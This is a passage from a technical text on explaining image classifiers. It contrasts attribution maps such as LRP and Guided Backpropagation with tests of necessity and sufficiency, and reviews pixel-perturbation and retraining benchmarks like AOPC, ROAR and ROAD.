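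With very little data, even the choice of features can be random. *What makes vertical federated learning work with thirteen samples?* (2026) used gradients to select features from biological measurements of corals. When only the random seed changed, the selected sets of features overlapped no more than randomly chosen sets would. A standard statistical test chose the same features every time.

*Improving 3D convolutional neural network comprehensibility via interactive visualization of relevance maps* (2020) reports that Eitel and colleagues trained ten networks on the same brain scans and found that LRP and Guided Backpropagation gave the most consistent maps of five methods. *Explainable deep learning models in medical image analysis* (2020), a review, describes a comparison of four methods across repeated trainings on brain scans. LRP was the most repeatable, including in the sum and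 density of relevance for the ten strongest brain regions.

For Guided Backpropagation, this consistency may have little to do with what the networks learned. Adebayo and colleagues applied the method to a hand X-ray, using a network trained to estimate bone age and the same network with completely random weights. The two maps were virtually indistinguishable.

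## Why high relevance does not show that a pixel was necessary

A pixel's relevance is its share of the score for one particular image. Whether the pixel was necessary depends on what the network would output if that pixel had a different value. A pixel can hold 90% of the score without being necessary. Changing a pixel with no relevance can also change the classification.

### Three claims about one pixel

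Someone who says that a pixel "caused" a classification may mean any of the following:

- The pixel affects this output. Changing its value in the image file changes the network's score or decision.
- The pixel is associated with the class in the data. Its values tend to differ between images of that class and other images.
- The thing that the pixel depicts causes the class in the world.

In Hesse and colleagues' skin cancer images, the coloured patch was associated with "benign" and affected the classifiers' scores, but sticking a patch next to a malignant lesion would not make the lesion benign. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) gives a similar example, in which treating a symptom of a genetic condition may change a model's prediction without changing the condition.

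Necessity belongs to the first claim, which concerns only the network and the numbers in the file. Chockler, Kelly and colleagues (2024) argue in *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers* that classifiers work on data rather than on what an image represents, and that covering some pixels leaves the values of the others unchanged. We can therefore change one pixel by itself, even if no camera would have produced the resulting image.

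### Exact definitions

A pixel is necessary relative to a given value if changing it to that value, with all other pixels fixed, changes the predicted class. A set of pixels is sufficient relative to a range of values if keeping its pixels fixed preserves the class whatever values in that range the other pixels take. A sufficient set is minimal if removing any pixel from it makes it insufficient.

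Both definitions need a stated value or range because the answer can depend on it. For the clean image in the two-pixel network, dark is −1, mid-grey is 0 and bright is +1:

| Change | Score | Still a "4"? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | Yes |
| Gap pixel to bright | −3 | No |
| Stroke pixel to dark | 0 | No |
| Gap pixel to mid-grey | 0 | No |
| Stroke pixel to mid-grey | 2 | Yes |

The decision requires a score above 0, so flipping either pixel to the opposite brightness undoes it. Both pixels are therefore necessary relative to the opposite brightness, but only the gap pixel is necessary relative to mid-grey. The class changes when the gap pixel reaches 0, whereas the stroke pixel can fade to any value above −1 without changing the class.

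If each pixel may be dark or bright, the only sufficient set contains both pixels. If a program instead masks the other pixel with mid-grey, the gap pixel alone is sufficient because the score is then 2.

### Three counterexamples

In the two-pixel network, basic LRP gives the gap pixel three times the relevance of the stroke pixel. Yet both pixels are equally necessary, because flipping either one undoes the decision.

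Changing the encoding can also remove a pixel's relevance without making the pixel any less necessary. If dark is coded as 0 and bright as 2, the gap pixel has a relevance of 0, but brightening it still changes the score from 3 to −3.

A pixel can have high relevance without being necessary, even in a network that only adds two inputs. Suppose the score is y = a + b, with a = b = 1, and the network assigns the class if y is above 0.5. Basic LRP gives each input a relevance of 1, half of the score. Setting either input to 0 leaves a score of 1, which is still above 0.5, so neither input is necessary for the classification.

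The table adds two variations on the sum. Necessity is judged here by switching a pixel to the opposite brightness, or by setting a or b to 0.

| Network | Threshold | Relevances | Necessary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two pixels, dark = −1 | 0 | Stroke 1, gap 3 | Both |
| Two pixels, dark = 0 | 0 | Stroke 2, gap 0 | Both |
| y = a + b | 0.5 | 1 and 1 | Neither |
| y = a + b | 1.5 | 1 and 1 | Both |
| y = 9a + b | 0.5 | 9 and 1 | Neither |

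Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 1.5 makes both inputs necessary without changing their relevances. LRP divides up the score without using the threshold, so its map can't show how much of the score the network could have lost without changing its decision. Guided Backpropagation doesn't use the threshold either, and gives a and b a value of 1 each at both thresholds. In a classifier with several classes, the highest score among the other classes acts as the threshold.

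Philosophers call this problem overdetermination. In *Explaining Image Classifiers*, Chockler and Halpern (2024) use the example of two arsonists who each drop a match in a dry forest, where one match would be enough to burn it down. The forest would have burned without either one of the matches, so neither was necessary. Under the definition of causation they use, the two matches together are a cause, because both would have to change to save the forest, and each match is part of that cause. The inputs a and b have the same status when the threshold is 0.5, so "part of a cause" describes them better than "necessary".

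### Saturation

Redundant inputs can also have zero relevance. Shrikumar and colleagues' network computes y = 1 − h, where h = ReLU(1 − i1 − i2), so its output stops rising once i1 + i2 reaches 1.

If both inputs are 1, the output is 1. Setting one input to 0 leaves the sum at 1, so the output doesn't change. Setting both to 0 lowers the output to 0. Neither input is necessary on its own, but the network needs at least one of them. A test that changes one pixel at a time would miss this, as Shrikumar and colleagues point out.

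The maps don't show it either. The gradient is zero here, so the plain gradient, Guided Backpropagation and basic LRP all give both inputs 0, and LRP assigns the whole output to the bias.

DeepLIFT, proposed by Shrikumar and colleagues, solves this by comparing each neuron's output with its output on a reference input. When both inputs are at a reference value of 0, h is 1 and y is 0, whereas in the actual image h is 0 and y is 1. The two inputs contributed equally to the change in h, so each gets 0.5, and these shares add up to the rise in y. This better explains where the output came from, but it doesn't show that either input was necessary, because the output would have been the same if only one of them had been removed.

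Shrikumar and colleagues also discuss the opposite failure, in which a necessary input gets no relevance. Their example is a network that outputs the smaller of two inputs, computed as i1 − ReLU(i1 − i2). If i1 = 2 and i2 = 1, basic LRP gives i1 a relevance of 0 and i2 a relevance of 1. But setting either input to 0 reduces the output to 0, so both are necessary for a positive output. DeepLIFT's simpler rule also gives all the importance to the smaller input. Its developers added another rule, RevealCancel, which treats positive and negative contributions separately.

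### Suppressor variables

A network may need a pixel that has no association with the class. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, show this with two inputs:

x1 = z + η

x2 = η

The class z is either +1 or −1, and η is a disturbance unrelated to it. In a photograph, x1 could be a pixel on the object and x2 a background pixel that records only the lighting. The score x1 − x2 equals z, so it classifies every image correctly. x2 is called a suppressor variable because the network subtracts it to remove the disturbance from x1.

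| Class z | Disturbance η | x1, x2 | Score | Basic LRP (x1, x2) | Score with x2 set to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 2 | 3, 2 | 1 | 3, −2 | 3 |
| −1 | 2 | 1, 2 | −1 | 1, −2 | 1 |

In the second image, setting x2 to 0 changes the sign of the score, so x2 is necessary for the correct answer. Yet x2 alone does not predict the class, because the lighting is the same on average for both classes. A reader who sees its relevance of −2 might wrongly conclude that images of the class tend to have darker backgrounds.

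Editing the file to raise x2 alone lowers the score, but turning up a lamp in the room raises x1 and x2 equally and leaves the score unchanged.

*cc-Shapley* (2026) explains suppression as collider bias. A collider is a variable that two others influence. Here, x1 is a collider because both the class and the lighting influence it. Learning the value of a collider creates an association between its causes. If x1 is 1, the class could be +1 with a disturbance of 0, or −1 with a disturbance of 2. The value of x2 distinguishes these two cases, although on its own it contains no information about the class.

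A suppressor can have a large weight. Wilming and colleagues show that when the disturbances in the two inputs are only partly correlated, the best linear classifier gives the suppressor, x2, a weight of −c · s1/s2 relative to x1. Here c is the correlation, and s1 and s2 are the standard deviations of the two disturbances. With variances of 0.8 and 0.5 and a correlation of 0.8, the weight on x2 is slightly larger in magnitude than the weight on x1.

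Haufe and colleagues list LRP, gradients, integrated gradients, SHAP and LIME among the methods that attribute importance to suppressors. Guided Backpropagation isn't on their list, but it would return the weights 1 and −1 here because a linear network has no ReLUs. Haufe and colleagues propose that a method should mark an input as important only if the input is statistically associated with the class. That requirement is sensible for a scientist who hopes to discover what distinguishes two diseases, but wrong for someone who wants to know what the network uses, because a map that gave x2 zero would hide an input that the network can't do without.

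When a map highlights something suspicious, such as a watermark, the network may be using it as a shortcut or correcting for it. *Feature salience* (2026) points out that a watermark can get high importance purely as a suppressor, which the network corrects for even though it carries no information about the class. Attribution alone can't show which is happening, but comparing how often the watermark appears in each class would help.

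The Pattern approach instead measures how each input varies with the model's output across the data. In the example, x1 gets 1 and x2 gets 0, so the scores show which input is associated with the output. The approach does not explain individual images, and the original version works only for linear models. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) develops a method for nonlinear ones.

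It is unclear how often suppressors distort maps in practice. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) found in simulations that LRP and many other methods assigned importance to suppressors, but described the practical effect of suppressors as hard to estimate.

### An impossibility result

These examples leave open whether a cleverer reading of the map could still predict what happens when a pixel changes. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that for some methods it can't, unless the reader knows more about the network. Their theorem covers methods with two properties:

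- Completeness: the attributions add up to the difference between the output for the image and the output for the baseline, or its average over several baselines.
- Linearity: if the network is a sum of functions that each depend on one input, each input gets the attribution that its own function would give it.

Integrated gradients and SHAP have both properties. Two functions of a single input v show why this causes trouble:

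A(v) = v

B(v) = 4v − 6·ReLU(v − 0.5)

A and B both equal 0 at the baseline v = 0 and 1 at v = 1, so a complete method gives v an attribution of 1 in both cases. But raising v to 1.1 raises A to 1.1 and lowers B to 0.8, so the attribution alone doesn't show whether a higher v would raise the output.

The theorem generalizes this. Suppose a reader uses an attribution to decide whether the output rises or falls near the image. Let specificity be the worst-case chance of recognizing a rising function, and sensitivity the worst-case chance of recognizing a falling one. Whatever rule the reader uses, specificity and sensitivity add up to at most 1. A coin toss reaches this limit, with 0.5 for each.

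The proof assumes that the baseline lies at least partly outside the range of values the reader is asking about. It also assumes that the set of possible networks includes functions that behave in any chosen way near the image and are piecewise linear elsewhere. ReLU networks of reasonable size meet the second condition.

The result concerns the worst case over all possible networks, so the problem may be less severe in a particular trained network. It does not apply to linear models. Completeness does give the exact change in output that would result from moving every input to the baseline at once.

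The theorem does not apply to plain gradients, and Bilodeau and colleagues prove that gradients correctly identify sensitivity to sufficiently small changes. For a similar reason, it does not apply to basic LRP either. In a network with biases, the pixel relevances need not add up to a difference from a baseline, and dividing a nonzero pixel's relevance by its value gives the gradient. But sensitivity to small changes is little help in judging whether a pixel was necessary, which usually involves a large change. In the two-pixel network, the gradient predicts that flipping the stroke pixel will lower the score by 2, but the score falls by 3.

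The problem also occurs outside contrived networks. For a simple family of polynomials, the sign of a complete and linear attribution is wrong between 25% and 50% of the time. Bilodeau and colleagues also trained ten networks on each of three image collections, including MNIST, and changed individual pixels by up to 10% of their range. Integrated gradients, SHAP, plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME predicted the effects about as well as random guessing. The test did not include LRP or Guided Backpropagation, and it was hard because it sampled only ten pixels at a time and a slight change to one pixel usually has little effect on an image classifier. On data with few inputs, gradients sometimes did much better than guessing.

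As an alternative, Bilodeau and colleagues suggest running the network many times on changed inputs. They calculate that about 20,000 runs would be enough to detect, with a sensitivity above 90%, whether a network responds to small changes in ten watermark pixels. This assumes that the output can't change faster than the input. The same formula gives about five runs for a single pixel, so the number of runs needed grows very quickly with the number of pixels.

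### Pertinent positives and negatives

Some methods search directly for pixels whose presence or absence determines the class. *Explanations based on the Missing* (Dhurandhar, Chen and colleagues, 2018) borrows the terms "pertinent positive" and "pertinent negative" from medicine. For example, a patient with a cough and fever but no chills probably has flu rather than pneumonia. The cough and fever are pertinent positives, and the absence of chills is a pertinent negative.

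For an image, a pertinent positive is a small part of the object that still gets the same class when everything else is background. A pertinent negative is a small feature that must be absent because adding it would change the class. For one handwritten 4, the pertinent negative was a horizontal line at the top that would turn it into a 9. *Efficient computation of contrastive explanations* (2020) argues that computing a pertinent negative is equivalent to computing a counterfactual, an altered input that gets a different class.

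The search for a pertinent negative minimizes a sum of penalties. One penalty is high while the classifier still predicts the original class. Others increase with the number of changed pixels and the size of the changes. An optional penalty uses an autoencoder, a network trained to reconstruct ordinary digits, to discourage results that don't look like digits.

In the two-pixel network, brightening the gap pixel from −1 to 0 is the smallest addition that removes the "4" classification. The pertinent positive is odder, because a faint trace of the stroke is enough for a "4". With the gap dark, a stroke pixel of −0.9 still gives a score of 0.2. Dhurandhar and colleagues include a setting that avoids such weak results by requiring a larger margin over the other classes.

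A pertinent negative is usually a group of pixels. A 4 must have no line across the top, but filling in one pixel of that gap would rarely change the class, so the individual blank pixels may not be necessary.

In their comparison, LRP treated the background as neutral and did not mark the missing line. The encoding or the propagation rule may be the cause, rather than LRP in general, since Bach and colleagues' maps gave strong relevance to the open top of a 4. But those maps didn't show how much of the gap would have to be filled to produce a 9.

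In every case that Dhurandhar and colleagues tested, the pertinent positives kept the predicted class and the pertinent negatives changed it. The method searches for these outcomes, so the result confirms that the search works, but not that it finds the smallest possible set. Each search takes nine rounds of 1,000 optimization steps.

### Sufficient reasons from logic

Logic-based methods look for a minimal set of inputs that provably fixes the class, whatever values the other inputs take. *Logic for Explainable AI* (2023) calls such a set a sufficient reason, and other authors call it an abductive explanation.

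*On The Reasons Behind Decisions* (2020) gives a small example with three true-or-false inputs. The classifier answers yes if X and Z are both true, or if Y is true and Z is false. When all three inputs are true, there are two sufficient reasons:

- X and Z are true, which satisfies the first condition.
- X and Y are true, which satisfies one of the conditions whatever Z is.

Only X appears in both sufficient reasons, and only X is necessary. Making X false changes the answer to no, while changing Y or Z alone doesn't. In general, for true-or-false inputs, the necessary inputs are the ones that appear in every sufficient reason. If changing one input undoes the decision, no set without that input can be sufficient. If an input is missing from at least one sufficient reason, changing it alone doesn't change the decision.

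Listing every sufficient reason for a decision can be impractical because there may be exponentially many, as *Three Modern Roles for Logic in AI* (2020) notes. *On The Reasons Behind Decisions* instead computes a single formula that represents them all. This takes time proportional to the size of the classifier, provided the classifier is already a suitable logical circuit. Converting a network into such a circuit is the difficult part. The published image example is a network that tells 0 from 1 in images of 16 by 16 pixels.

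Larger networks need another approach. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) uses a verifier, a program that proves whether a network's class can change within a specified range of inputs. The standard procedure starts with all the pixels fixed and frees them one at a time. If the verifier proves that the class can't change, the pixel stays free. Otherwise the procedure fixes it again. The guarantee covers only limited changes to the free pixels, so a set of fixed pixels that is sufficient against slight changes in brightness may fail if a blank free pixel turns fully black.

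The resulting set is minimal, meaning that no pixel can be dropped from it, but the image may contain a smaller one. Finding the smallest set is harder. *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons* (2025) proves that this problem is NP-complete for ReLU networks even when the other inputs take fixed baseline values, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. If the other inputs may vary, the problem belongs to a class that researchers believe is even harder.

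*FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) speeds up the process by calculating bounds on the output, which make it possible to discard many irrelevant inputs without testing them in a particular order. It reports smaller sets and shorter running times than an earlier method on medium to large networks. Because the bounds are approximate, the sets may contain unnecessary pixels, and the paper includes a way to estimate how far the sets are from minimal.

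### Explanations from actual causality

Chockler and colleagues weaken the guarantee to make the search practical. They look for a minimal set of pixels from which the model still predicts the same class when all other pixels are replaced with a chosen value. Finding such a set exactly is still intractable, so their program, ReX, approximates it.

ReX divides the image into four random rectangles and masks them in every combination. It then subdivides the parts that were enough to keep the class. After 20 runs with different starting rectangles, it ranks the pixels and reveals them in that order until the original class returns. ReX needs no access to the network's weights or gradients.

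A photograph of a starfish contained four separate sufficient sets of pixels. As in the sum y = a + b, any one set would do, and the network doesn't obviously need the others. Some pixels may still be necessary, because adding evidence to an image can also change its class. In *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*, Kelly and Chockler (2025) found a set of pixels in a photograph that ResNet-50 classified as "ladybug". Revealing at most 20 more pixels changed the class to a young newt, but the network classified the full photograph as a ladybug again.

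Kelly and Chockler therefore test necessity separately. They call a set of pixels necessary if masking the whole set changes the class, and complete if it is both necessary and sufficient. For a photograph of a washbasin, the sufficient set was very small and gave the class a confidence of only 0.04, compared with 0.6 for the full image. The complete set gave a confidence of 0.757, and masking it changed the classification to "toilet seat".

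The sets of pixels that ReX found sufficient for the class averaged about 4% of the image, but reproducing the original image's confidence took about 53%. Much of an image can thus affect the score even when a small part is enough for the model to predict the class.

Kelly and Chockler prove that their sufficient sets match the logic-based ones if the sets have to hold for every possible input. ReX doesn't check every input. In their experiments, it masks pixels with zeros, so its results are relative to that value.

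### What attribution is good for

The methods differ in both their cost and the question they answer.

| Method | What it finds | Computation for one image |
|---|---|---|
| Guided Backpropagation or LRP | A number for every pixel | One forward and one backward pass |
| Changing each pixel to one stated value | Individually necessary pixels | One forward pass per pixel |
| Pertinent negatives | A small addition that changes the class | 9,000 optimization steps |
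| Sufficient reasons with a verifier | Pixels that secure the class within a proven range | About one verifier query per pixel |
| ReX | Pixels that keep the class when the rest is masked | About 6 seconds on ResNet-50 |

Testing every pixel of a 28 by 28 digit individually takes only 784 forward passes. But individual tests miss redundant pixels, and there are 306,936 pairs to test. Larger groups soon become too numerous to test. An attribution map can help us choose where to start. For example, if it highlights the open top of a 4, we can test the effect of filling in that region.

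ReX also starts with a ranking of pixels, and other methods can supply one. Kelly and Chockler used rankings from Grad-CAM and LIME with the same search procedure and found valid sufficient and complete sets, though these were often larger. LRP's ranking did worse in Chockler and colleagues' comparison. On ImageNet photographs, ResNet-50 recovered the original class after 3% of the image was revealed in ReX's order, 5% in Grad-CAM's and 27% in LRP's. The LRP maps came from Captum's implementation, which didn't run on the other two networks, and another propagation rule might have done better. Scattered pixels may also be harder for a network to recognize than a compact region of the same size.

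A map is therefore most useful for choosing which pixels to test first. If changing the strongest region doesn't change the class, the weaker regions need testing too, both separately and together, because neither input in the saturated network had any relevance, yet removing both reduced the output to 0.

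## Testing a reading by changing pixels

Basic LRP gives the gap pixel in the two-pixel network a relevance of 3, which suggests that the pixel supports "4" by staying dark. If so, brightening the pixel should lower the score for "4". We can check this by editing the image and running the network again.

### Writing the reading as a prediction

The claim "the network looks at the top of the 4" is hard to test because it doesn't predict any change in the output. A testable version would be, "If ink fills the open top of this 4, the score for '4' will fall and the score for '9' will rise." The test has five steps:

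1. Write down the prediction before changing anything.
2. Choose the pixels and their new value. A small region is usually better than one pixel, because neighbouring pixels often carry the same information.
3. Change those pixels and leave the rest of the image alone.
4. Record the scores for all classes, not just the probabilities.
5. Make the same change to randomly chosen pixels and to pixels with near-zero relevance, using patches of the same size and shape.

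Suppose filling the gap lowers the score for "4" from 12 to 5. This drop of 7 is little evidence that the gap's position matters if similar patches elsewhere on the blank paper lower the score by 6 on average. If 100 such patches lower it by 1 on average and never by more than 3, the position clearly matters.

The next table shows the test on the two-pixel network, where dark is −1, bright is +1 and the score for "9" is h2.

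| Change | Score for "4" | Score for "9" |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 1 |
| Gap pixel to black | 3 | 1 |
| Gap pixel to mid-grey | 0 | 2 |
| Gap pixel to white | −3 | 3 |
| Stroke pixel to black | 0 | 0 |
| Stroke pixel to mid-grey | 2 | 0 |
| Stroke pixel to white | 3 | 1 |

Whitening the gap pixel turns the 4 into a 9. Blackening the stroke pixel lowers the scores for both "4" and "9", so the image looks less like either digit. You couldn't tell these two changes apart from the score for "4" alone.

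The table also shows why a gap pixel must be brightened to test it. Many tests "remove" a pixel by setting it to black, but a gap pixel is already black, so the scores stay the same. A reader could wrongly conclude that the pixel doesn't matter, although whitening it lowers the score for "4" by 6. With black ink on white paper, the gaps are already white, so whitening them changes nothing. Replacing pixels with the dataset's average colour is also a weak test for digits, because that colour is close to the background. Subtracting the original image from the altered one shows whether the tested pixels changed.

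### Flipping pixels in handwritten digits

Bach and colleagues ran this kind of test on the 1,011 threes and 983 fours in their test set. Paper pixels had the value −1 and ink pixels +1, so multiplying a pixel by −1 switched it from one to the other. They flipped pixels in the order given by the LRP map and recorded the network's average prediction.

| Pixels flipped first | Class the map explained | Result |
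|---|---|---|
| Blank pixels with the highest positive relevance | The true digit | The prediction for the true digit fell quickly, and threes became eights |
| Any pixels with the highest positive relevance | The true digit | The prediction for the true digit fell sharply |
| Pixels with relevance closest to zero | The true digit | The prediction for the true digit fell very slowly |
| Pixels with the most negative relevance | 8 for the threes, 9 for the fours | The prediction for the true digit fell sharply, and the prediction for the wrong digit rose |

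The first row tests the reading of gaps directly, since it involves only blank pixels. The change from 3 to 8 is stronger evidence than the drop in the prediction. Almost any damage might make a 3 less convincing, but the map gave a reason to expect an 8 if the gaps were filled.

The fourth row tests negative relevance. After a certain share of the flips, the network classified the threes as eights. The flips turned the fours into a noisy blob on top of a stick rather than a clean nine, but the prediction for "9" still rose moderately.

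Digits are easy to test this way because nearly every pixel is either black or white, with an obvious opposite. Bach and colleagues point out that a grey box might hide a flower in a photograph but not a grey road or a koala's fur. They also acknowledge that digits slightly favour their method. The results are averages over many images, so a reading of a single image of a 4 still needs its own test.

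### Region perturbation in photographs

Samek and colleagues extended the test to photographs by replacing square regions with random colours. Each region was 9 by 9 pixels. They started with the region that the map ranked highest and continued for 100 steps, by which point they had replaced 15.7% of the image. They summarized the result as the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC):

AOPC = 1/(L + 1) × sum over k from 0 to L of (f(x₀) − f(x_k))

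Here f(x₀) is the score of the original image, f(x_k) is the score after k replacements, and L is the number of steps. They then averaged the result over all images. The AOPC is high if the score falls early, so a higher value suggests that the map ranked the important regions first.

Samek and colleagues used 5,040 images from each of three collections and repeated the random replacements ten times. LRP did better than the deconvnet and sensitivity maps on all three. On one collection, SUN397, sensitivity maps did worse than a random order. They suggest this is because the classifier was trained on a different collection, so its gradients were less reliable on these images. The study didn't include Guided Backpropagation.

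### How the replacement value can decide the winner

The two-pixel network shows how much an AOPC depends on the replacement. Basic LRP ranks the gap pixel first, with 3 against 1. Guided Backpropagation ranks the stroke pixel first if we keep the signs, with 2 against −2. If we flip the gap pixel and then the stroke pixel, the score goes from 3 to −3 to −1, so the AOPC is (0 + 6 + 4)/3 = 3.33. The other replacements give:

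| Replacement | AOPC, gap first (basic LRP) | AOPC, stroke first (Guided Backpropagation) |
|---|---|---|
| Opposite brightness | 3.33 | 2.33 |
| White | 4 | 2 |
| Mid-grey | 2.33 | 1.67 |
| Black | 1 | 2 |

The LRP order wins in three rows but loses when the test blacks pixels out, because its first step then changes nothing.

Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) prove in *Back to the Baseline* that the same problem exists for linear models. Setting a pixel to zero removes its weight times its value from the score. Gradient times input calculates this product, so it ranks the pixels in the best possible order. If the test adds random noise instead, the score changes by the weight times the noise, and the pixel's original value makes no difference. Plain gradients then give the best order. A method can therefore score best because its formula matches the test. Basic LRP is the same as gradient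 times input in a ReLU network, so a test that replaces pixels with zero probably favours it.

Deep networks have the same problem. Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024), in *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, ranked three methods with two kinds of replacement. One copied the missing parts from random training images, and the other filled them in with a diffusion model, a type of image generator. They also tested removing either the most or the least influential parts first.

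| Replacement | Order of removal | Best | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training images | Most influential first | Integrated gradients | LRP | Plain gradient |
| Training images | Least influential first | LRP | Plain gradient | Integrated gradients |
| Diffusion model | Most influential first | LRP | Plain gradient | Integrated gradients |
| Diffusion model | Least influential first | Integrated gradients | LRP | Plain gradient |

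Integrated gradients ranks first or last, depending on the test. LRP never ranks last, which is mildly encouraging, but a paper that reported only one of these rows could mislead readers.

### Altered images are unlike the training data

A network's output may also change because the altered image is unlike anything in its training data. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour. The accuracy of a trained ResNet-50 fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. New networks trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53%. The altered photographs still contained most of the information needed to classify them, so most of the original drop came from their unfamiliar appearance.

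The pattern of the changed pixels also affects the score. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) used pixel flipping to compare several methods, including Guided Backpropagation, with random noise as a control. It found that changing isolated pixels scattered over an image contributes to the fall in the score, apart from any information the change removes. Random controls should therefore have the same shape as the tested region, because comparing a solid patch with scattered pixels would mix up the effect of the pattern with the effect of the lost information.

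A fast initial drop can also be misleading. In *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020), changing pixels in the order given by integrated gradients made the score fall fastest at first, but then it levelled off. The review links this to adversarial examples, which are small, specific changes that fool a network, and reports that LRP didn't have this problem. *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025) found that LRP and one other method had the steepest first drop on a ResNet-18, and treated this as a sign of faithfulness. A steep first drop is better evidence if the score keeps falling afterwards.

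Blücher and colleagues compared two versions of ResNet-50 and found that one still confidently recognized images with large areas replaced by a constant colour, while the other didn't. The first was trained on heavily altered images and had learned to ignore blank patches. A replacement that works on one network may therefore be a poor choice for another, even if both have the same architecture.

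### Removing pixels and retraining

Hooker and colleagues proposed remove-and-retrain (ROAR) to test whether accuracy falls because the removed pixels held information or because the altered images look unfamiliar to the network. They compute a map for every training and test image, replace the highest-ranked pixels with the average colour, and train a new network on the altered images. If the new network is much less accurate, the removed pixels probably contained important information.

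They first checked the idea on artificial data with 16 inputs, only 4 of them informative. They removed the uninformative inputs first, which is the worst possible order. Without retraining, accuracy fell fairly quickly, which made this order look useful. With retraining, accuracy stayed level until all the uninformative inputs, 75% of the total, were gone.

The table shows the results for photographs. Each number is the average ImageNet accuracy of five ResNet-50 networks trained for that setting, so a lower number means the map found more important pixels. The Sobel filter, an edge detector, is a control. The last column is for the average of 15 squared guided maps, each made from a noisy copy of the image.

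| Pixels replaced | Random | Sobel filter | Guided Backpropagation | Guided Backpropagation, squared and averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 72.65% | 72.89% | 72.29% | 69.74% |
| 30% | 71.02% | 71.94% | 71.91% | 60.56% |
| 50% | 69.13% | 71.61% | 71.18% | 52.21% |
| 70% | 67.06% | 70.56% | 71.48% | 34.98% |
| 90% | 63.53% | 65.94% | 70.38% | 15.53% |

Guided Backpropagation was slightly better than random at 10% and clearly worse from 50% onwards. The same happened on photographs of birds and food. Plain gradients and integrated gradients also did worse than random on ImageNet at 90%. The study didn't include LRP.

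Much of this poor result may come from how the test treats signs. It removes pixels from the most positive to the most negative, so after 90% are gone, the strongest negative values remain. In a guided map, these often lie along the edges of the object, so the new network can still recognize it. Squaring a single guided map before ranking the pixels improved its result by 8.43% at the 90% level, and squared maps did slightly better than random. Hooker and colleagues conclude that magnitude may indicate importance better than direction does.

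In 2026, Cai, Ardoin and colleagues called the same flaw the "Sign issue" in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme*. In their example with integrated gradients, the strongly negative pixels left in the image revealed the shape of a kite. Ranking pixels by magnitude removed them and brought accuracy to 6% below that with random removal.

They also recommend keeping the highest-ranked pixels instead of removing them, and then retraining only the network's last layer. With a tenth of the data and a tenth of the training rounds, this is about 100 times as fast as full retraining. Hooker and colleagues had also tried keeping pixels, but found that the results barely differed between methods.

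Retraining has a more basic limitation for someone reading a single map. The new network may use evidence that the original network ignored, so the test partly measures what the images contain. If two regions contain the same information, removing one may not lower the accuracy. ROAR compares methods over a whole dataset, so it can't show whether the open top of a particular 4 affected a particular score.

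### More natural replacements

Another approach is to make the altered image look more natural. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022) showed that filling removed pixels with a constant colour is a problem even after retraining, because the shape of the removed area can reveal the class. For example, a bird-shaped hole would reveal a bird. A network given only the shapes could recover almost as much class information as one given the altered images.

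The paper's alternative, ROAD, fills each removed pixel from its neighbours and adds a little noise. *H-Sets* (2026) uses ROAD because ordinary deletion tests create artificial patterns and ROAR requires retraining the model, which takes a lot of compute.

However, these natural replacements can hide the effect of a gap. The neighbours of a blank pixel in the open top of a 4 are mostly blank too, so blurring the pixel or filling it from its neighbours leaves it almost unchanged. To test whether the gap must stay blank, we have to add ink, and a short stroke across the top would look more natural than scattered black pixels.

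Synthetic images can avoid some of these problems. *FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) introduced a dataset of artificial birds in which researchers can remove a whole part, such as the beak. Removing a part is a meaningful change and doesn't leave a grey hole in the image. The test requires a network trained on these birds, so it is more useful for testing an attribution method than for checking a saliency map of a real photograph.

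Picard and colleagues tested how well common replacements remove information and how natural they leave the image. None did well on both. With most of them, the network confidently predicted a class even when the replacement filled the entire image. They propose an artificial image designed to produce no activity in the network's second-to-last layer. It improves the trade-off, but it has to be made separately for each network.

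### Do the tests agree?

*Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), a survey, found that ROAR, ROAD, deletion and insertion usually rank the same methods differently. Deletion removes the highest-ranked pixels first, while insertion restores them to an empty image. The survey also describes Fake-CAM, a deliberately wrong map that can score higher than leading methods on existing tests. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) found that blurring a finished map often improves its ROAD result, although blurring adds no information about the network.

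Blücher and colleagues propose measuring the gap between two curves, one for removing the least influential parts first and one for removing the most influential parts first. This gave consistent rankings across 40 ways of removing parts of an image. Picard and colleagues tested more methods and replacements and found that the measure didn't make rankings entirely consistent. They also found that insertion rankings are more stable than deletion rankings, but that 80% of the insertion score comes from images far from the training data, so stable rankings can still be wrong.

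In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) ran deletion tests on breast MRI scans, using four replacements for the deleted pixels. The table shows the area under the network's confidence curve, where lower is better. HiResCAM is a variant of Grad-CAM, and Gradient Attention Rollout combines a transformer's attention weights with gradients.

| Replacement | Random order | Grad-CAM | Gradient Attention Rollout | HiResCAM |
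|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme black | 0.355 | 0.347 | 0.346 | 0.358 |
| Darkest value in the scan | 0.476 | 0.323 | 0.327 | 0.388 |
| Extreme white | 0.409 | 0.332 | 0.342 | 0.383 |
| Removed from attention | 0.512 | 0.336 | 0.336 | 0.417 |

With extreme black, all three methods look about the same as a random order. In the last row, each patch is dropped from the transformer's calculation instead of being painted over, and the methods are clearly better than random. Poolpol and colleagues conclude that fixed values make the methods look similar to random masking, but their figures show this clearly only for extreme black. The classifier was right only 57% of the time, so a more accurate one might give different rankings.

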